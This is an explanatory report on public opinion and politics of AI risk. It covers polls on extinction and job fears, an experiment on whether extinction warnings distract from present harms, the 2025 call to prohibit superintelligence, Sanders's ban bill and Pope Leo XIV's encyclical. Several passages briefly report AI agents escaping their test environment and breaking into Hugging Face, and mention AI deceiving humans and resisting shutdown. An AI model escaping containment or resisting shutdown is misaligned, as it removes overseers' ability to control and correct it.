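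The subject used to be less partisan. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found no real difference between Democrats and Republicans in 2023. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether Harris or Trump would handle AI regulation better, the parties were 65 points apart, but that was the smallest gap on any issue it tested. Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found no significant effect of politics on overall concern.

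Trump's opposition to slowing down AI may be dividing voters by party, because they often follow their own party's leader and distrust the other's. If so, opinion may polarise further. But politicians don't split strictly along party lines. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action on AI.

Age has a less consistent effect. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of AI development (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more sceptical of AI, including about its effect on jobs. But two polls from the spring gave conflicting results on jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic,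 whereas CBS News (2026) found in May that they were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

CBS suggested that familiarity with AI may reassure the young, but it doesn't seem to reassure people about extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may worry more because they learn what the systems can do, or people who find AI impressive may both use it more and fear it more.

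### Jobs and extinction

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In its May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI will increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs available in the country. Of those polled, 65% expected a decrease and 18% an increase.

If 65% of Americans expect fewer jobs and 63% see at least a moderate risk of destruction, at least 28% must believe both, because the two figures add up to 128%, and as many as 63% could. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 41% would hold both (0.65 × 0.63). The true figure is probably above 41%, because the September CBS poll found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

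The two fears don't appear to divide Americans into rival camps the way they sometimes divide specialists. The Associated Press and NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said people relate to it.

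A general distrust of AI, or of the people who build it, could produce both fears. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks those leaders are careless or greedy has reason to expect both that AI will cause layoffs and that its makers will lose control of it.

The link is weaker for a person's own job. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 72% were not concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, while 36% were concerned about it ending the human race. At least 8% of respondents must therefore have been concerned about extinction but not about their own work, so for some people, fear of extinction is more than personal job insecurity.

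### After September, and outside the United States

The Associated Press and NORC published their poll on October 8. Of those surveyed, 64% thought the pace of AI development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Unease was still widespread in early October, but a question about speed doesn't measure whether fear for human survival stayed at its September level.

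Polls from other countries mostly measure more general attitudes. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, concludes that both Americans and Britons may be more concerned than optimistic, although results vary between surveys. It also finds that people generally expect AI to increase unemployment, but most North Americans and Europeans don't expect to lose their own jobs to it in the next few years. In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more inclined to see the benefits of various uses of AI. A similar divide has appeared more recently in the United States.

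The closest foreign equivalent to the American questions is in the German study, which asked how likely it is that AI will destroy humanity within ten years. The public rated this unlikely on average, but an average doesn't show what share of people are afraid.

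## An experiment on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In the American polls, fear of extinction and fear for jobs seem to go together. Critics have argued since 2023 that extinction warnings draw attention away from biased software, disinformation and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people. Headlines about extinction made participants more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The experiment could not show whether such warnings take news coverage, research money and legislators' time away from those harms.

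### The charge

In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of "sci-fi" presented as science and asked people to focus on bias, discrimination and misinformation, which AI was already making worse. In June the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Bender (2023), writing with Alex Hanna, argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI companies use alarming research reports to turn regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios and away from the damage their products do now.

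Critics can argue that extinction warnings distract from present harms without dismissing the risk. Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Techdirt, called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

Some of the public agree that other things matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 26% of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 36% of those, or about 9% of the public, mentioned more important priorities. Many of them were thinking of climate change rather than biased algorithms.

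The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms mixes a claim about individuals with one about institutions. Individuals may have a limited supply of concern, so that someone who starts to fear extinction cares less about deepfakes. Institutions have limited time and money. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, only four remain for everything else, even if every member is as worried about bias as before. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about individuals.

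### What participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

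The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

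Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI would cause, or be able to cause, a given outcome ("capability"), whether the outcome would occur within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). The first experiment measured only capability. The second measured likelihood and impact instead, because Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing the two up. The third used all three measures.

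The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. If they distracted people, the figures for immediate harms should be negative.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
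| Capability, immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

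A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Only one of the seven figures for immediate harms is negative. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and it did not show the same drop. But it had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the headlines distracted Britons.

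The third experiment found no effect, which does not prove there is none, but it was large enough to rule out a big one. Its unadjusted P value for impact was 0.45, which implies a 95% range from about −0.2 to +0.4 points on a ten-point scale. A fall of much more than 0.2 points would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data.

Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because the end of humanity should outrank almost anything else. The German public in Brauner and colleagues' study also gave the destruction of humanity a surprisingly mild score. People may not take such questions literally, or may find it hard to give the top rating to an outcome they consider far-fetched.

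Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend extinction warnings, since she announced the paper as showing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls this wording obnoxious, but argues that any bias it reveals would have worked against the result.

### The limits of five headlines

Participants read for a few minutes and answered immediately, but distraction could build up over months, as people hear about extinction every week and stop following stories about biased hiring software. It could also have happened before the experiment, since by 2024 many participants, including those assigned no headlines, had probably seen a year of news about extinction. If that news had lowered their concern about present harms, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

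People could also rate every risk a 10, so nobody had to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the earlier experiments to rank the risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. These measures come closer to a real choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

Longer exposure can move opinions much further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard raised their median probability of existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, from 50% to 70%. Those who knew less beforehand tended to shift more. The increase may not carry over to other people, because everyone surveyed had chosen to attend and a starting median of 50% is far from typical. The paper reports shifts in views of existential risk, not of present harms.

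The public setting has also changed since 2024. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 drew more than 110 million views. People who hear a message repeatedly, from friends as well as newspapers, may respond differently from people who read five headlines in a paid survey. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is about as much as her data can support.

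### News coverage, money and legislators' time

The claim about institutions needs other evidence. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings distract from present harms in agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

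News coverage gives little support to the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted reporting from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks, especially economic and political ones, received the most coverage. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks, though they ranked fourth in Europe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that news media emphasise tangible harms to society more than the research literature does. Extinction could still have taken space from a particular neglected subject, but it didn't dominate the news. Both analyses predate the events of 2026, when extinction became a much bigger story.

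In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In their reconstruction, critics attribute four effects to talk of extinction: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

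They found most of the links unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics, measured by web searches, held steady or grew, and foundations kept funding groups that work on it.

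This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings push every other concern aside, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that they draw some attention away. Newsom's veto stopped the bill on catastrophic risk only after legislators had spent time on it, and steady funding for AI ethics doesn't show how much the field would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, researchers who worry about discrimination may want to clean biased material out of training data, which may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer.

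*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Critics and defenders of extinction warnings agree that addressing AI's present harms would also help to prevent longer-term existential risks. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, four critics argue this about work on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and Swoboda and colleagues say much the same about regulating current harms. To the extent that they are right, the two problems compete less for people's time.

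### Which warnings move people to act

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18. In each set, people chose the messages most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

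Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They also point to web searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. They want to use concern about jobs and children to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Nate Soares, who doubts that such rules would stop superintelligence, advises the opposite. Concrete harms seem to motivate more people in the message test, but the test can't show whether such rules would work.

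A British trial supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 experiment in which Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. Those who read about extinction were the least willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

Both tests came before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, which gave campaigners a concrete example of AI escaping control. In focus groups later that month and in August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found an argument for safety rules that appealed to men and women on both sides of politics. The argument began with jobs, harm to children and privacy, then turned to the breach, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and have no comparison group, but the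 result suggests that campaigners can use present harms to introduce the risk of extinction instead of choosing between the two.

People's response to a warning may also depend on who gives it. Hoes and Gilardi kept the source constant by styling every headline like one newspaper's. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research going back to the 1940s, which found that voters took their cues mainly from opinion leaders they knew in their own communities. If the same is true of AI, people might respond more strongly to a warning from their pastor or union representative than to the same words in a headline. Researchers could test this by having several speakers deliver the same text and comparing how their audiences react.

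## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and its non-technical signatories

In October 2025 a retired admiral, a British prince, several actors and a former adviser to President Trump joined some of the world's best-known AI scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories gave different reasons for supporting it. By the following autumn, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban in Congress. Trump opposed restrictions that might help China catch up.

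### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists possible harms, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security threats and human extinction.

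The institute launched the statement on October 22, as Nolan reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025). The Center for AI Safety soon counted over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement's page later listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

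The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so meeting them would allow the prohibition to end but not require it. People who want a few years of research and people who want a permanent ban can therefore both sign. Yoshua Bengio wrote of learning how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry wrote that there is no need for superintelligence, and that by definition nobody could understand or control it. If Fry is right, scientists could never honestly reach the required consensus, and the prohibition would be permanent.

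### Who signed, and what they feared

Hardin (2026) names prominent signatories and quotes some of them in the institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The table groups some of the signatories by kind.

| Kind | Signatories | A concern one of them gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | A significant chance of human extinction, by developers' own account (Russell) |
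| Political figures | Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama; Steve Bannon, who advised Trump; Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | Damage to "the very foundations of our common humanity" (Robinson) |
| Military and security figures | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Jon Wolfsthal, former National Security Council official | A lethal technology escaping human control (Wolfsthal) |
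| Media figures and actors | Glenn Beck, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Companies that groom children, addict people to junk content and sell advertising (Gordon-Levitt) |
| Religious figures | Paolo Benanti, Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore | Machines that people cannot control (Kim) |

Gordon-Levitt's complaint would fit the disruption-focused position, while Russell's is about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement warned only of extinction and proposed no specific remedy. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition and lists several dangers, so a signature is good evidence that someone opposes a rush to superintelligence but weak evidence about their p(doom). Wolfsthal objected to treating the subject as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

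The signatories are politically diverse, since Bannon and Rice agree on little else, but Hardin names no sitting member of Congress. Former officials and broadcasters can sign without having to write the law or answer for its consequences.

### The poll published with it

Public support is one of the statement's two conditions, and the institute released a survey to show that superintelligence lacks it. For the survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5. According to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. In Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*,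 the breakdown is 30% for "never" and 34% for waiting for proof.

If scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% might join the 16% who already accepted development at a normal commercial pace or faster. Half the public would then be in favour and 30% still against, with most of the rest ambivalent. The statement sets no threshold for "strong" support, so people could argue over whether this level was enough.

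Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who want development as fast as possible from 100%. The 95% therefore includes people who would leave superintelligence to ordinary business decisions and people with no clear view.

Respondents also rated six reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Extinction and loss of control were each rated a good reason by 66%, concentrated power by 65%, and a transformation of society and its values, the lowest of the six, by 61%. These figures are too close to show which danger matters most to people. About 23% rated possible extinction a bad reason not to develop the technology. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, and others probably meant that extinction itself would be bad.

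Bryson Gillette reports that people who know more about AI worry more. Among those with high knowledge scores, 79% considered extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the score depends on judging what AI can already do, and the pollsters counted deceiving humans and acting to prevent a shutdown among those abilities. Someone who believes AI can do these things gets a higher score and also has more reason to be afraid, so part of the link comes from how the test is scored.

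The pollsters also described superhuman AI before asking about it. They mentioned both benefits and risks, but added that many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks. Without that statement, the 64% figure might have been lower.

### Vagueness, China and lost cures

The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a scientific consensus exists. Researchers' estimates of the risk varied widely in AI Impacts' latest survey, so a consensus seems far off by any measure. It is also unclear what would be prohibited, because the preamble defines superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release requires it to outperform them only on "most". A system that outperformed everyone on two thirds of these tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

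Russell tells critics that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. This makes it sound like the testing rules for a new medicine, although the signatories used the word "prohibition". A better defence of the vagueness is that the institute wanted to show how many people oppose a rush, and lawmakers can write definitions later. But then a long list of names is no evidence that a workable law exists. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* makes a similar point about several recent petitions, whose supporters agree that AI needs controls but not on their scope, timing or mechanism.

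Other opponents argue that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replies that superintelligence would threaten every country wherever it was built, so an American ban must come with agreements to prevent it elsewhere. Sanders compares such agreements to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

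The two sides disagree mainly about whether whoever builds superintelligence could control it. If they could, the first country to build it would gain enormous power, and holding back would be dangerous. If nobody could control it, winning the race would be as bad as losing it, and China would have its own reasons to stop. Even then, each government would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Team Human, a campaign backed by popular YouTube creators, proposes monitoring specialised chips and creating an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

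A ban could also delay medical advances. After a congresswoman called for one in November 2026, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Many of the 2025 signatories answer that specialised AI tools can find cures without superintelligence. That answer works for a prohibition limited to superintelligence, but less well for proposals like Sanders's, which also pause the training of other powerful models.

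### Sanders: losing control of AI

Sanders at first treated loss of control as one worry among many. His earlier Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, mentions in its first paragraph "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet. But the questions he wanted to answer began with the power of a few billionaires, went on to jobs, democracy, teenagers who befriend chatbots, the environment and war, and ended with the threat to human control. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Gizmodo reports that it would last until Congress passed laws to review AI systems before release, prevent job displacement, and keep data centres from raising electricity prices or worsening climate change.

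By September 2026 Sanders was putting loss of control first. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Introducing the bill, he called AI "an existential threat to humanity" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). He still attacks "Big Tech oligarchs", so he seems to have kept his other concerns while giving this one priority. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), he and Representative Greg Casar cite the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July.

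Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the 2025 statement allows the prohibition to end. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the department would adjust every year. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, but 10,000 such chips would take less than two weeks. Inspectors could look for installations of that size, which is easier than judging how intelligent a model is. However, better training methods could produce a dangerous system with fewer operations.

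The ban defines superintelligence by ability. According to The Standard, the House bill covers AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, uses a wider definition that includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. That definition could arguably apply to models already on sale.

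Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who takes the doomer position that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". His statement commits him only to the view that the risk is unacceptable.

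### Trump: losing to China

Trump sees slowing down as the main danger. In a September 14 post quoted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. On the same day, China's foreign ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering, so opposing a slowdown does not by itself serve American interests over Chinese ones.

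Trump said the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration's order on AI includes measures against national security risks, though it rules out mandatory licences for new models. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that Amodei and Altman could slow down without new rules. They could, but their competitors would be free to keep going, which is why Amodei wanted companies to agree on limits together.

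On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. He called it "morally binding", according to an Associated Press report published by WSVN, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings, though they had already adopted or promised some of these measures. The signatories acknowledged that the steps might later become law, but Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology.

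Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company had missed or hidden, but one that reports its findings to the company's own board has no evident power to stop a dangerous project.

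### Other politicians and civic leaders

Neither party is united behind Sanders or Trump. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Among Democrats, Obama wants laws that address safety, employment and children's well-being, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. Kamala Harris wants a responsible slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China. Obama's priorities combine the positions focused on disruption and on safety, while Harris's proposals are closer to Amodei's than to Sanders's ban.

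On September 8, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. Later that month, the leaders of Norway and Finland started a more moderate joint statement. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* reports that the statement's supporters want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and possibly a new international institution. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed.

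Trade unions have joined the debate through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, endorsed it. The obvious reason for unions to get involved is AI's effect on their members' work and pay. But Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the risk of extinction, also endorsed the declaration, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Like the signatories of the 2025 statement, its endorsers can want humans in charge for different reasons.

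Local opposition to data centres is a clearer case of politics focused on social disruption. Tom's Hardware reports that on November 3, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, most voters opposed data centres where the issue was on the ballot. It attributes the backlash largely to electricity bills, noise and other local effects. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence as soon as her party took control. Such a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

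## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

Religious figures played only a small part in the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative documents a pope can write. In *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") he argues that even the people who build AI understand it poorly, that slowing its development can be responsible, and that a few people should not decide what values it follows. Safety campaigners want much of what he recommends, but his argument rests on human dignity, and most of it would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction. In July, Nobel laureates and others meeting at the Vatican's invitation went further and called for a coordinated slowdown.

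### What an encyclical is

An encyclical is a public letter in which a pope teaches about faith or morals. Popes traditionally wrote to bishops, but since the 1960s they have often also addressed everyone "of good will". Popes don't normally use encyclicals to define dogma. According to *Lumen Gentium*, a 1964 document of the Second Vatican Council, Catholics owe a pope's ordinary teaching "religious submission of mind and will", which is less than the assent of faith they owe to dogma.

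This authority is weaker on practical questions. In a 1990 instruction, *Donum Veritatis*, the Vatican's doctrinal office accepted that church documents on such matters may have shortcomings, because bishops and their advisers have not always considered the full complexity of a question. A Catholic who thinks that Leo has misjudged how well engineers understand their models, or that a slowdown would fail, is therefore disagreeing about facts and policy, whereas one who rejects the idea that people matter more than efficiency contradicts church teaching.

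Leo signed the encyclical on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it on May 25, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII responded to industrialisation by defending workers' right to organise and to earn a living wage. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of that letter. He described AI as part of another industrial revolution, with new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

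He also presented the encyclical himself, which most popes have left to cardinals. The Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) quotes him calling AI an "epochal turning point" and reports that he warned against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the AI experts at the presentation, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*.

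### Slowing down and choosing values

In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" and says that even the people who make them understand them poorly. Some AI researchers describe them in similar terms. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits Olah, who tries to understand what happens inside these systems, with the saying that engineers grow generative AI more than they build it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same observation near the start of their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone.

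But their conclusion also depends on claims about a superintelligence's goals and power, and someone can accept paragraph 98 without accepting those claims. A system that nobody fully understands can also do ordinary harm, for example when a bank can't explain why its software refused a loan.

In paragraph 106, Leo defends slower development as a possible way of caring for people responsibly, whereas companies often treat delay as a loss of sales or cures. This is a weaker claim than a call for a pause, because it leaves open when a slowdown is needed, how long it should last and who should enforce it. Amodei, by contrast, proposed a plan in September for how companies and governments might agree on limits.

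A slower pace can also mean either slower deployment or slower development. To protect workers, companies mainly need to introduce AI gradually, giving people time to retrain and governments time to adapt. To prevent a loss of control, they may need to slow the training of new models, even ones they never release. If a laboratory stopped selling its best models but kept improving them in private, it would spare many jobs but do little to prevent a loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were still in testing.

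In paragraph 107, Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people decide which values a system follows. If a company solved the technical problem completely, so that its AI always did what the company intended, the owners could use it for whatever they wanted, including censorship or the removal of their rivals. Better alignment would make this danger worse, because a tyrant can do more with an AI that reliably follows orders.

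Many people in AI safety share this fear, including most of those surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security, but they might disagree with Leo about the remedy. One way to prevent a loss of control is to restrict advanced AI to a few closely supervised laboratories, which would leave decisions about its values to even fewer people. Making it widely available, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would avoid this but give up containment.

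### Disarmament and salvation

In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed". He has used similar language since his first appearance as pope, when he wished the crowd a peace that was "unarmed and disarming". The word could mean keeping AI out of weapons, or ending the contest among companies and countries to dominate through it. A government could keep AI out of weapons and still race to build superintelligence. Ending the contest would affect AI laboratories much more directly, including those that do no military work.

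In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo discusses transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. He sees it as promising salvation through technology. Christians believe that salvation comes from God, so in their view technology could not provide it even by abolishing death.

This criticism is about what AI's supporters hope for, so it applies even if AI turns out to be safe. It also separates Leo from some of those who most want to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky defended transhumanism in his essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, and he fears misaligned AI partly because it would destroy the long, healthy future he hopes for. He and the pope could support the same treaty but disagree about what humanity should do with the extra time.

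### Work, truth and war

The later chapters cover work, truth and war, on which there was already much Catholic teaching. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished what work produces from what it does for the person who works. If a machine writes better reports than a clerk, the output improves, but the clerk may lose a means of developing her abilities and contributing to other people's lives, and she would not get that back if the state replaced her wage. Measuring the effects of AI only by income and output would therefore miss part of the harm.

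The nearest precedent is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. The note, which has less authority than an encyclical, warns that AI can deskill workers and subject them to automated surveillance, and that fake images and recordings can gradually undermine the foundations of society.

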